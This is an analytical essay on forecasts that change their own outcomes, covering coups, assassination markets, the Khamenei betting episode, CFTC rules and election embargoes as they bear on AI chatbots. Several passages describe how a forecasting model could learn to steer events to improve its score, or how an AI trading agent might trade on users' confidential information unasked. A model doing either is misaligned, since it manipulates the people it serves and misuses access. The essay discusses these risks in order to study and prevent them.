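Researchers disagree about which number is honest when people react strongly to a forecast. Chan wants forecasters to report the private 80%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the fixed point as honest, because it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. The fixed point is more useful to someone making plans, who needs to know the chance now that the forecast is public. The two numbers are the same when only one person sees the forecast and does nothing that affects the race. A chatbot with millions of users would need to give the fixed point if they reacted strongly.

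### When more than one forecast is correct

The argument from 1954 shows that at least one fixed point exists, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Under the response they assumed for readers, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. The 60% forecast is unstable, because publishing a slightly lower figure makes the actual chance lower than that figure, and publishing a slightly higher one makes the actual chance higher than that figure.

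Palacio-Vera distinguishes this case from the self-defeating one by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic on a road tends to clear it. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. When almost everyone is a tracker and believes a public forecast, that forecast can turn out to be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible beforehand, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

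A forecast can effectively pick the winner of an election when voters are trying to unite behind one challenger. Suppose A has 40% of the vote, B and C have 30% each, and supporters of B and C would rather see either of them win than A. A forecast gives B an 84% chance and C almost none, so half of C's supporters switch to B. B now leads A by 45% to 40%, and if the standard deviation of that lead is 5 points, B's chance of winning is about 84%. The forecast is correct, but it would also have been correct with B and C exchanged. If the forecast instead makes A the overwhelming favourite and rates B and C equally, nobody has a reason to switch and A probably wins. A forecast is most likely to have this effect when the two challengers are level and voters have no other way to choose between them, such as an earlier round of voting or one party's endorsement of the other.

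### Coups as a coordination problem

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup face a similar problem. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to War on the Rocks, most interviewees said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they supported. They felt that their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers forced them to choose the side more likely to win.

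While a coup is under way, it is hard for officers to judge which side will win. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, so each officer tries to work out what the others will do. Plotters take advantage of this by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. If the bluff works, the officers join and the claim becomes true.

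Suppose a coup attempt has a 5% chance of success if officers expect it to fail and an 80% chance if they expect it to succeed. The officers have no strong expectation yet, and they all see and believe a published forecast. If the forecaster says 5%, they stay with the government and the chance is 5%. If the forecaster says 80%, they join the plotters and the chance is 80%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, and the forecaster's choice between them helps decide who governs the country.

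The example depends on officers believing the forecast and knowing that other officers have seen it too. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh's argument builds on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A broadcast that the whole army hears can create common knowledge much more easily than a chatbot's answer on one officer's phone, because that officer can't tell whether the commander across town has seen the same number. This privacy gives some protection, but less if a television station reports the number or officers know that everyone is asking the same chatbot.

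A forecast's effect also depends on when officers see it. During an attempt, they may have only hours to choose a side, and a forecast could be one of the few signals they have. A forecast for the coming year reaches them before there are sides to choose, though a high chance of success might still encourage plotters to try. It would be less likely to encourage them if the government had already survived an attempt. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers want to join a coup only if others do. After a failed attempt, they may never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal.

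### What would show that a forecast had affected a coup

Singh's research makes it plausible that a published forecast could help a coup succeed, but it covers soldiers' behaviour and the plotters' own claims, not outside forecasts. Anyone who wants to ban coup forecasts for this reason should be asked for an actual case. A convincing case might involve an officer who admits to changing sides after seeing an outside estimate, or a plot that gained recruits soon after a widely reported forecast and for no other apparent reason.

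Researchers could search interviews and court-martial records for cases where a forecast affected a coup. They could also compare countries just above and just below the cut-off in a published list of the countries most at risk. Coups are so rare that this comparison would detect only a large effect, and it would test the effect of a published list rather than of a forecast made during an attempt. It would still be better evidence than an example with invented probabilities.

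A published warning could also prevent a coup. The government might move loyal troops to the capital or settle a dispute over pay, and the forecast would then look like a false alarm. But the government might instead use the forecast as an excuse to arrest opponents who had nothing to do with any plot. An estimate from a well-known AI model could make the government's claims about an invented plot more believable abroad.

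*Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing what is likely to happen if a forecast is published with what is likely if it isn't. By that test, a forecast isn't to blame for a coup that would have happened anyway. The comparison should cover effects that a forecaster's accuracy record doesn't measure. These include the harm from not publishing, such as an aid agency leaving its supplies in the capital because it had no warning, and repression, even when no coup takes place.

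### Why accuracy doesn't settle what to publish

The government described earlier arrests suspects when the published chance of a coup passes 10%. If instead the probability of arrests rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 8% to certainty at 12%, there is a fixed point at 9.75%. A forecaster who always published about 10% in such situations would be well calibrated. But the actual chance of a coup would always be either 15%, without the arrests, or 3%, with them, and an embassy deciding whether to send families home would want to know which.

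Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general result of this kind. Forecasters can always achieve calibration by publishing forecasts, observing the results and adjusting. This works even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, provided that forecasters sometimes choose at random between forecasts. However, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so getting it down to about one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 forecasts. It may be feasible to collect that much data on patients or students, but not on coups.

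Calibrated forecasts can still be useless when they change the event they predict. In Perdomo's example, the event's actual chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any forecast over 50%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. Yet the average squared error is 0.25, which is the same as always saying 50% and the highest of any forecast in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% would give an error of only 0.01, because the outcome would then match the forecast 99% of the time.

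So a forecaster who cares only about calibration may say nothing useful, and one who cares only about the score has a reason to make the world more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering", as opposed to learning. In the coup example, the expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.16 for the 80% forecast, so a forecaster trying to maximise accuracy would choose the first and help the government. If the coup had a 98% chance of success once officers expected it to succeed, the second score would be about 0.02, and the same forecaster would help the plotters, in both cases without considering which outcome is better for the country.

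The record wouldn't show afterwards whether a forecast had changed the event. If a forecaster gives a coup a 5% chance of succeeding and it fails, the forecast looks good, and nobody sees what would have happened after a forecast of 80%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such situations to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

A language model wouldn't necessarily try to steer events. If its developers train it only on questions that were already settled, it can't have improved its score by changing the outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways the incentive could still arise. A model might learn to search for whichever forecast it expects to score best, or developers might keep the versions that score best on live questions, including some that did well partly by influencing events. The opportunity to influence events is small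 in a forecasting contest that few voters or officers read. It would be larger if a company scored the forecasts its chatbot gives to millions of users and trained the model on the results.

### Conditional forecasts

One proposed remedy is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. If officials introduce social distancing whenever a forecaster predicts many cases, and distancing prevents them, no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Similarly, the forecaster who couldn't give a correct probability for the coup can say "15% if the government doesn't arrest the suspects and 3% if it does". Both figures stay correct whatever the government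 decides after reading them.

This works only if the forecast affects the event entirely through the response in the condition. Voters' reactions can still make "A has an 80% chance if turnout is at least 60%" wrong if the forecast also causes some of them to change candidates. The condition and the event also must not share a hidden cause. If the government makes arrests mainly when its secret police have found a serious plot, the years with arrests will include the most dangerous ones, and a forecaster who relies on past cases may wrongly conclude that arrests don't help.

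Conditional forecasts are less convenient for users, because someone who asks whether there will be a coup still has to estimate how likely the arrests are. The details can also help the wrong people. A forecast of "5% if the presidential guard stays loyal and 80% if it defects" would be valuable to an embassy, but it also identifies the unit that plotters most need to recruit.

Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to steer events either. The following example adapts one that Hudson repeats from earlier work. Suppose a party is choosing between X, who would have a 50% chance of winning the election, and Y, who would have a 25% chance. If the forecaster honestly reports both numbers, the party nominates X and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that X has only a 20% chance, the party nominates Y and halves its chance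 of winning. The forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19, because the forecast for Y is honest and Y's result is easier to predict. Nobody can test the false forecast for X, because X never runs.

### Competing forecasters and other scoring rules

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each for outperforming the other. Steering the party towards Y then gains a forecaster nothing, because it makes the race easier for both to predict. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one forecaster gives X a 20% chance, the other honestly says 50%, and the party goes by the more favourable estimate for each candidate. It nominates X, and the liar's expected score is 0.34 against the honest forecaster's 0.25, where lower is better. Hudson proves that forecasters rewarded this way end up reporting honestly on the best option. In a simple simulated environment, models trained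 this way could also unlearn manipulation they had picked up earlier.

The main proof assumes that the forecasters know the true chances and that a single decision maker chooses among the options. An electorate or a divided army has no single decision maker. Two models trained on mostly the same data might also make the same mistake, and neither would gain by exposing it. Competition removes only the forecasters' motive to steer events, so if officers believe whatever both forecasters publish, either 5% or 80% would still turn out to be correct.

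Changing the scoring rule can help in simpler cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on it, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. This is impossible with three or more outcomes, so the method could work for a run-off but not for a first round with five candidates. Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat amount and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported their beliefs, but admits that it is unclear how to penalise an AI system. Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual chance, which removes the reward for making the event predictable. But for a yes-or-no event, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap requires at least two independent outcomes under the same conditions, and each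 election happens only once.

### How people react to an AI's prediction

All of these models assume some reaction to the forecast, and people might react more strongly to a chatbot's forecast if they think AI is unusually good at predicting what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 participants, that tested whether such a belief changes people's choices.

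The experiment used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A always contained $1, and box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take B alone. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. But someone who thinks the AI can predict their choice may expect $3 from taking only B and $1 from taking both.

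In the first experiment, 41% of people took only box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and about 15% with a random process. No AI had predicted anything, and participants received no information about its accuracy, so simply believing that it had made a prediction led some people to give up a guaranteed dollar.

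A third experiment used everyday situations, such as a job interview, and also tested predictions by human experts. People made the equivalent choice in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. This is some evidence that a chatbot's forecast is no more influential than the same forecast from a respected analyst, though a chatbot may reach more people.

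In the last experiment, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the other half, that they would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The improvement, which came from the group predicted to take both boxes, also has a simpler explanation. Box B was empty every time for these people, and many of them learned to take the guaranteed dollar as well.

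The experiments therefore show that people's beliefs about a predictor can affect their choices, but not that people obey a forecast they have read. Participants chose before they saw the prediction, which concerned only their own behaviour and determined how much money was in the box. A voter who reads that candidate A has a 70% chance of winning sees the forecast before choosing, and it is about what millions of other people will do. A closer test would show people a chatbot's forecast for a group decision, vary the number at random and pay them according to what the group chose. If each participant also knew whether the others had seen the same number, the experiment could measure how much protection private answers give.

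## Leaders' deaths and the worry about assassination markets

Forecasts of a leader's death, unlike election forecasts, raise the concern that someone might kill to make a prediction come true. This concern comes from assassination markets, which are betting schemes in which someone can profit by causing the death that people are betting on. Critics fear that a chatbot's forecasts could contribute to such a market.

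In eighteenth-century London, people bought insurance on the lives of public figures they had no connection with, and profited if those people died. Parliament banned such policies in 1774 and required buyers to have an interest in the person staying alive, which gave them less reason to want the payout.

### Jim Bell and the Policy Analysis Market

The modern idea of an assassination market comes from *Assassination Politics*, an essay that the American engineer Jim Bell circulated online in the mid-1990s. Bell imagined people anonymously paying into a prize for whoever correctly predicted when a named official would die. The killer would be best placed to predict the date, so the prediction would be a way to collect payment for a murder. Without the prize, a correct prediction would earn nothing and give no one a new reason to kill.

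An ordinary prediction market isn't meant to pay for killings, but it can still give someone a reason to kill. A killer who had bet on a leader's death could collect money from traders who bet that the leader would survive, even if the market's operators and other traders never intended that.

This possibility helped end the Policy Analysis Market, a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that would have let people trade on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it on 28 July 2003. They pointed to examples on the project's website that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and Wyden called the plan "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began.

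Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, has since defended it, pointing out that the offending examples were a small part of a sample web page and that the project was mainly about broader trends such as economic growth and political stability. He also argued that the stakes would have been too small to pay for an attack, that terrorists with money to invest could already make far larger bets on the stock market, and that any trades they made on the Pentagon's market would have warned intelligence agencies.

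The 9/11 Commission investigated unusual share trades before the attacks of 2001 and found innocent explanations for them, so in the best-known case the attackers apparently didn't try to profit by trading on their plans. The Pentagon cancelled its market before it opened, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the market would have done harm.

The point about small stakes is much weaker for today's commercial markets. Trading on prediction markets registered in the United States passed $25 billion in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates them. A warning's value also depends on who receives it. The other side in a war can read public prices too, and Hanson later considered hiding some prices for reasons like this.

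### The bets on Ali Khamenei

On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, an Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, the country's 86-year-old supreme leader. Traders had been betting for weeks on when he would leave office. Many used Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, or the offshore international site of its rival Polymarket.

Reports of the sums differ. For Kalshi's market, Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026) gives more than $54 million. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, gives about $21.7 million, perhaps because Kalshi offered several deadlines and the lower figure covers only one. For Polymarket, Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports more than $115 million since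 mid-January. DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt* gives $529 million, apparently confusing this market with another Polymarket contract, on the date of the American strikes.

Breen also found comparable contracts on two smaller platforms. (The Gemini in the table is a cryptocurrency company, not Google's chatbot.)

| Platform | What the contract asked | How it treated death | Outcome |
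|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Would Khamenei be out of office by a given date? | Settled at the last price before the death | Traders received that price, plus refunds |
| Polymarket | Would he be out by 28 February? | Counted as leaving office | In dispute, with no payout by 3 March |
| Gemini | Would he remain in office through a given date, 31 March or later? | Counted as leaving office | "No" won |
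| PredictIt | Would he vacate the office by 1 May? | Counted as leaving office | "Yes" won |

Kalshi's rule was a death carve-out, a contract term that removes the normal payout when a leader leaves office by dying. It applied if the leader left "solely because they have died", according to 404 Media's *Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has No Bottom*. Many traders hadn't noticed the rule and expected $1 per contract. Kalshi had also promoted the market on social media for days, which made them angrier.

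Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the carve-out had been in the published rules from the start, but accepted that the company should display such terms more clearly. Kalshi refunded all fees and reimbursed net losses, though the contract didn't require it to. Mansour said that no trader had lost money, but some disputed this. On 2 March the company filed a change to its general rulebook that lets it settle a contract at the last price before death if the contract's main subject dies. It can also halt trading if it reasonably believes that a death has happened or is imminent, though anyone watching would then know that Kalshi thought something was wrong.

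Polymarket traders agreed that Khamenei was dead, but the contract's outcome depended on a "consensus of credible reporting". They disagreed about whether the reports published on 28 February amounted to one before the deadline.

### The suspected insider trades

Some of the bets looked as if they came from people who knew about the strike beforehand. An account called Magamyman made more than $553,000 on Polymarket from bets on Iran and Khamenei placed shortly before the strike. DL News reports that six new accounts bet hours before the strike that Khamenei would be out, and later closed $1.2 million in trades. Polymarket's international site doesn't require customers to prove who they are, so it is hard to find out who was behind these accounts. The White House denied that anyone close to President Trump was involved.

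Well-timed bets don't prove inside knowledge, because people had been betting on a war for weeks and, with so much money staked on the date, some were bound to guess correctly. But other cases make it reasonable to suspect inside knowledge. In February, Israel charged two people with using classified information to bet on attacks during the war with Iran in June 2025. In April, the CFTC charged an American service member with insider trading on contracts about Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader whom US forces had captured in January.

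There is no sign that the bets influenced Israel's decision to kill Khamenei. The episode therefore suggests that people can profit from knowing about a killing in advance, which is a different danger from the one in Bell's essay. It still matters because a bet on a secret operation may reveal it.

### How much a death carve-out removes

Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents and pays $1 if a leader leaves office this year for any reason, including death. Someone who buys one and then causes the leader's death makes 80 cents. At that price, 100,000 contracts would cost $20,000 and return a profit of $80,000, although buying so many would push up the price and reduce the profit.

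Now suppose the contract has a carve-out, and the price has risen to 25 cents by the time the leader dies. The buyer receives 25 cents per contract, a profit of 5 cents, or $5,000 on 100,000 contracts. The carve-out removes about 94% of the profit from the death.

The carve-out doesn't remove gains from price rises before the death. Someone who knew an attack was coming could buy at 20 cents and sell at 45 when the first explosions made the leader's fall look more likely, without waiting to see whether the leader survived. The moment used to set the last price also matters. If the exchange uses the last trade before officials confirm the death, early reports may already have pushed the price to 90 cents, and the carve-out then removes very little. Kalshi's rule refers to the death itself, but Michigan Public and DL News both describe a settlement based on the price before confirmation. Domer,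 a well-known trader, suggested cancelling every trade made between the first attack and the halt, which would have dealt with this problem better.

A carve-out also covers only the contract it is written into. The same death could raise the price of a contract on whether the regime will fall, or the price of oil. Defending Kalshi, Mansour similarly said that oil futures can act as proxies for war and death, but that a market which settles directly on a death is different. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for financial reform, disagrees. She told NPR that people could see such bets only as "a proxy for war or assassination" and that the Khamenei market shouldn't have existed.

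Carve-outs also change what a price means. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of leaving office alive this year and a 12% chance of dying in office, which is roughly what a life table gives for a man of Khamenei's age. A contract that counts death as leaving should trade at about 22 cents. With a carve-out for death, the contract pays $1 if he leaves alive and its own last price, P, if he dies. If the price stays level until then, P = 0.10 + 0.12P, so P is about 11 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance that the leader would be gone by the end of the year would underestimate it by about half.

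### The American rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the CFTC ban a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it should prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events".

In 2011 the CFTC adopted a regulation that barred exchanges from listing contracts involving these activities, and it was still in force when Khamenei died. Exchanges interpreted it differently. Mansour said that regulated American companies couldn't offer a market that settled directly on someone's death, yet Gemini, which the CFTC also regulates, treated Khamenei's death like any other departure from office when it settled its contracts. So did PredictIt, which operates under a letter from CFTC staff that limits it to political questions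 "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination".

The CFTC has since rewritten the rule. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) recounts that the agency proposed a stricter ban on all five categories in 2024, withdrew that plan on 4 February 2026 and published a new proposal in June. It approved the final version on 4 December. A contract now involves assassination only if its settlement depends on an assassination or something about one. By the same test, a contract on oil shipments doesn't involve war, even if a war would reduce them.

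The CFTC expects to find contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Its new rule doesn't ban any contract automatically. The agency must start a review within ten days of a contract's listing and then has 90 days to decide, or longer if the exchange agrees. If it hasn't decided by then, the contract can stay. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so it can't apply before February 2027.

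Contracts on whether a leader will be "out" are the difficult case, because they don't mention killing. The June proposal gives the example of a contract on whether Maduro would be out of office by a certain date. That contract would involve assassination, because killing him would meet the condition. It would not if it counted only listed kinds of departure, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. The law firm Cahill describes the aim as stopping an ordinary-looking contract from working as a "backdoor assassination contract". Proskauer, in *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Event Contracts*, reads the proposal as allowing a payout for a natural death but not for a killing. An exchange should check how the final rule treats the Maduro example before relying on it.

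Kalshi's exception is broader because it covers every death. This is more practical, since a contract that pays only for natural deaths can't settle until people agree on the cause, and some governments lie about how their leaders died.

The CFTC gave several reasons for opposing contracts on assassination, terrorism and war. The contracts could reward violence. Plotters could trade to mislead the authorities, and officials could be tempted to profit from secrets. The public would learn little from the prices, because the people who know most aren't allowed to trade. Anyone who discovers a plot should report it instead of betting on it.

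However, the proposal also counts the risk of pushing trade to less regulated foreign markets as a reason not to ban a contract. In the Khamenei case, the best-documented suspicious bets were on Polymarket's offshore site, which many Americans reach by hiding their location. The charges over the Maduro bets show that the agency can sometimes pursue traders on unregistered platforms, but it has to identify them first.

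Some critics want tougher action. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the Khamenei bets by promising a bill to outlaw them. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the law and burdening themselves with unnecessary procedure. Lincoln told the CFTC in April that contracts which help people manage real economic risks should be legal, but even Lincoln wants it to prohibit contracts on the assassination of a named person.

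### Paying for a death and forecasting one

The main objection to assassination markets is that someone could profit by betting on a leader's death and then killing the leader. That objection doesn't apply when a chatbot gives a 75-year-old president a 4% chance of dying in office this year, because the forecast, like a life table or a newspaper article about the succession, pays nobody if the president dies.

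A would-be killer also has less use for the forecast than almost anyone else, because the killer is about to change the risk it estimates. The 4% is an estimate given everything a forecaster knows, and it is more useful to an embassy, which has to plan around that risk.

A forecast can still affect a betting market that pays out on a leader's death. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents and a model puts the chance at 30%, a user who trusts the model expects to make 10 cents per contract by buying it. This is ordinary speculation and doesn't require the user to harm anyone. Someone who bought the contract at 20 cents and then killed the leader would make 80 cents with or without the forecast, or 70 cents if other buyers had already pushed the price to 30. The forecast might attract more traders, which would make it easier for a killer to place a large bet, but the danger still comes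 from a contract that pays out on a death. An AI company that took a share of the trading fees on such contracts would be harder to defend, since it would earn more when more people bet on the death.

The distinction between paying and forecasting also blurs when AI agents can trade. If an agent buys contracts that pay when a leader dies, its user stands to gain from the death, and the company has helped create that incentive. An agent with access to its user's email might trade on confidential information without being asked to. Many copies of the same model might also make the same trade at once and move the price, which would then appear to confirm their forecast. These are reasons for a company to prevent its agents from trading on deaths, but it can still let a model estimate a leader's chance of dying.

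### Leaks and leaders who look vulnerable

Prediction markets leak secrets because they reward people for trading on secret information. A chatbot offers no such reward, but it could still reveal a planned operation. For example, someone in a defence ministry might paste part of the plan into a conversation, and it could reach other users if the company trained on the conversation or shared it between accounts. Companies should keep conversations separate anyway, and doing so would address this risk.

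Even a model that uses only public information could help expose a secret operation, by connecting scattered reports that few people would have put together or by repeating a market price that insiders have already moved. Such a warning could endanger the soldiers in the operation, but it could also save the target's life. The risk is greatest when the question concerns a particular person over the next few hours or days, since a forecast for the coming year gives very little indication of whether an operation will happen tonight.

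A high estimate might also weaken a leader by making others expect a change. Officials could look for a new patron and rivals could organise, much as officers in a coup join the side they expect to win. This effect is probably small for natural deaths, because officials and rivals already know that the leader is old. It could be larger if the model appeared to confirm a rumour about a hidden illness. A model can limit this effect by explaining that its estimate is based mostly on the leader's age, and by not treating an unverified rumour as a diagnosis.

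A 4% chance of death that comes almost entirely from natural causes doesn't show that the president is easy to attack, though the number might still make a would-be killer think an attack is feasible. The concern is much stronger when the answer is about the president's protection.

### Distress and indignity

Some people object to death forecasts even when nobody is in danger. The leader's family may find it cruel to see a percentage put on a loved one's death, and supporters may find it offensive. Part of the anger in 2003 was of this kind. People were repelled by the idea of the government running such a market even before they knew how it would work.

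The objection is strongest when the forecast is for amusement or profit. It is weaker for a head of state whose death could start a fight over the succession, because that would affect millions of people, and newspapers discuss leaders' ages and health for the same reason. It is stronger for a leader's children or a retired politician, because the public has little need for the forecast. A model can reduce the offence by answering soberly and leaving out medical speculation, but some people will still find the number itself disrespectful.

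### A mortality estimate and an assessment of exposure

Requests for a leader's mortality estimate and for an assessment of their exposure to attack can sound alike, and both can be answered with a percentage. A mortality estimate is the chance that the leader will die within a given period, based on age, sex, publicly known illness and how often leaders in general are assassinated. An assessment of exposure covers how easily someone could attack this particular leader, based on their movements, guards and weaknesses in protection. Mortality estimates are useful to people preparing for a succession. Assessments of exposure mainly help bodyguards and attackers, and a public chatbot can't tell which of them is asking.

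One way to tell mortality questions from exposure questions is to ask which facts would change the answer. If a new diagnosis would change the answer but a new security arrangement wouldn't, the question is about mortality. Narrowing the time and place makes a question more about exposure. "Will the president die in office this year?" is about mortality, but the chance of the president being killed at a particular public appearance depends almost entirely on security. Ranking leaders by how easy they would be to kill also assesses exposure, even if the user calls it a forecast.

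Conditional forecasts make a coup estimate more useful, but they need special care when the subject is a leader's death. A model can reasonably estimate how the chance of death would change if a reported illness proved serious, but estimating how it would change if the leader altered their protection would show an attacker what to look for.

Leaving out a leader's exposure to attack usually makes a forecast only slightly less accurate. Assassination is only a small part of an elderly leader's risk of death, and nobody could check a finer adjustment for the quality of the guards. After a failed attempt, the estimated probability of death should rise. A model can base the increase on how often leaders who survived one attack faced another, without discussing how this one nearly succeeded.

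Relying on a leader's age alone can do much more harm in a war. By that measure, Khamenei had only about a 1% chance of dying in the five weeks before the end of February 2026. That figure would have badly misled an embassy in Tehran, because by then the main danger to him was an attack. A model's answer about him in those weeks should have included a warning that the estimate left out the risk of war and that the true chance could be much higher. The embassy could then have asked how likely a strike on Tehran was. The answer would have helped it decide whether to evacuate, and nobody would have had to assess how well Khamenei was protected.

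## Election laws that restrict polls, forecasts and chatbots

The American rule on assassination contracts applies to exchanges, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a probability, but election law sometimes might. Many countries ban publishing polls around a vote. India's Election Commission interprets the country's ban as covering predictions by astrologers, and Brazil restricts what AI companies' chatbots may do when users ask about candidates. None of these laws mentions a model's probability that a candidate will win, so a company has to judge from the wording whether the laws cover it.

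### Poll embargoes

A poll embargo is a legal ban on publishing polls or forecasts for a period around a vote. Legislators usually argue that late polls sway voters and that nobody has time to expose a faulty or invented poll released the day before. The evidence that late polls sway voters is mixed. Where voting takes several days, an embargo also stops news of how early voters chose from influencing later ones.

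France's law of 19 July 1977, as amended, forbids publishing, distributing or commenting on election polls on the day before each round of voting and on the day itself. The law defines a poll as a survey of a sample of people, and it has long treated simulations of a vote based on polls as polls too. Suppose a chatbot tells a user on the Saturday before a French election that the last polls had candidate A on 52%, which gives A an 84% chance of winning. That answer comments on a poll and may count as a simulation. A newspaper that put the same sentence on its website on Friday could leave it there, because the law allows material already online to stay up.

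Italy's embargo is much longer. Law 28 of 2000 bars publishing poll results in the 15 days before a vote, even if pollsters did the interviews earlier. Parties still commission private polls, so the embargo mainly affects the public. Some Italian websites have evaded it by reporting leaked polls as the results of horse races in which the horses stand for parties. A user could ask a chatbot which horse will win, and a filter for the word "election" would miss the question.

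Embargoes restrict political speech when people most want it, and courts have struck some down. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, held that the country's week-long ban violated the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, and parliament shortened the ban the following year. In *Thomson Newspapers v Canada* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a ban on new polls in the last three days of a campaign. The government had argued that voters needed protection from inaccurate polls that nobody could rebut in time. The majority found little evidence of this harm. It noted that the ban also kept accurate polls from voters, and that a duty to publish the methods would have been less restrictive.

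The same reasoning would support a forecast that comes with its method and a record of past accuracy. It is a stronger argument against a ban of several weeks than against one that lasts only until voting ends.

### India's ban and the astrologers

India holds large elections in phases, so some people vote weeks after others. Section 126A of the Representation of the People Act bans anyone from conducting an exit poll, publishing its results or spreading them "in any other manner, whatsoever" during a period set by the election authority (Election Commission of India, 2025). The period can run from the start of voting on the first day until half an hour after the last polls close. In 2021, the Commission set it at 34 days, from 27 March to 29 April (Election Commission of India, 2021). The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

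According to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills for Indian legislators, the Supreme Court had overturned the Commission's earlier attempts to restrict opinion and exit polls. In 2004 the attorney general advised that banning their publication would breach the constitution's guarantee of free speech. Parliament later passed section 126A anyway, which gave the Commission a statute to rely on.

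The Commission applies the exit poll ban to forecasts too, although the Act defines an exit poll as a survey of how people have voted, which would seem to exclude a forecaster who has interviewed nobody. The Quint reported that during the 2017 state elections, a television panel projected how many seats each party would win in Uttar Pradesh while exit polls were illegal. The Commission responded on 30 March with an advisory to the media. According to NDTV, the advisory said that predictions by astrologers, tarot readers, political analysts "or by any persons" in the prohibited period violate the spirit of section 126A. Scroll.in's *Ban on political analysis by astrologers, tarot readers until voting is over* adds that any analysis predicting a margin or a number of seats would count as an exit poll. The Commission repeated the advisory in 2019 and 2020. For the 2019 general election, the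 prohibited period ran from 11 April to 19 May, according to The Weekend Leader's *EC bars media from predicting results in poll period* (2019).

The advisory from India's Election Commission is the closest precedent for a forecast that isn't based on a survey, but its legal force is doubtful. Courts usually interpret criminal laws narrowly, and one might well refuse to punish somebody for breaching the spirit of a section whose wording covers only surveys. The Commission also addressed the advisory to broadcasters and the press, not to AI companies. Still, the advisory was meant to stop predictions from influencing people who had yet to vote, and a chatbot that gives a party an 80% chance of winning could influence them at least as easily as a horoscope. A company that wants to follow the Commission's reading would need to withhold both seat projections and probabilities of winning for the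 whole restricted period. India also bans opinion polls in the 48 hours before voting, according to NDTV.

### Brazil's rules for chatbots

In Brazil, judges run elections. The Superior Electoral Court, known as the TSE, issues detailed rules before each one, and on 2 March 2026 it unanimously approved new rules on campaigning for that October's general election. A paragraph of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids companies that offer AI systems to do the following, even if the user asks:

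- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions;
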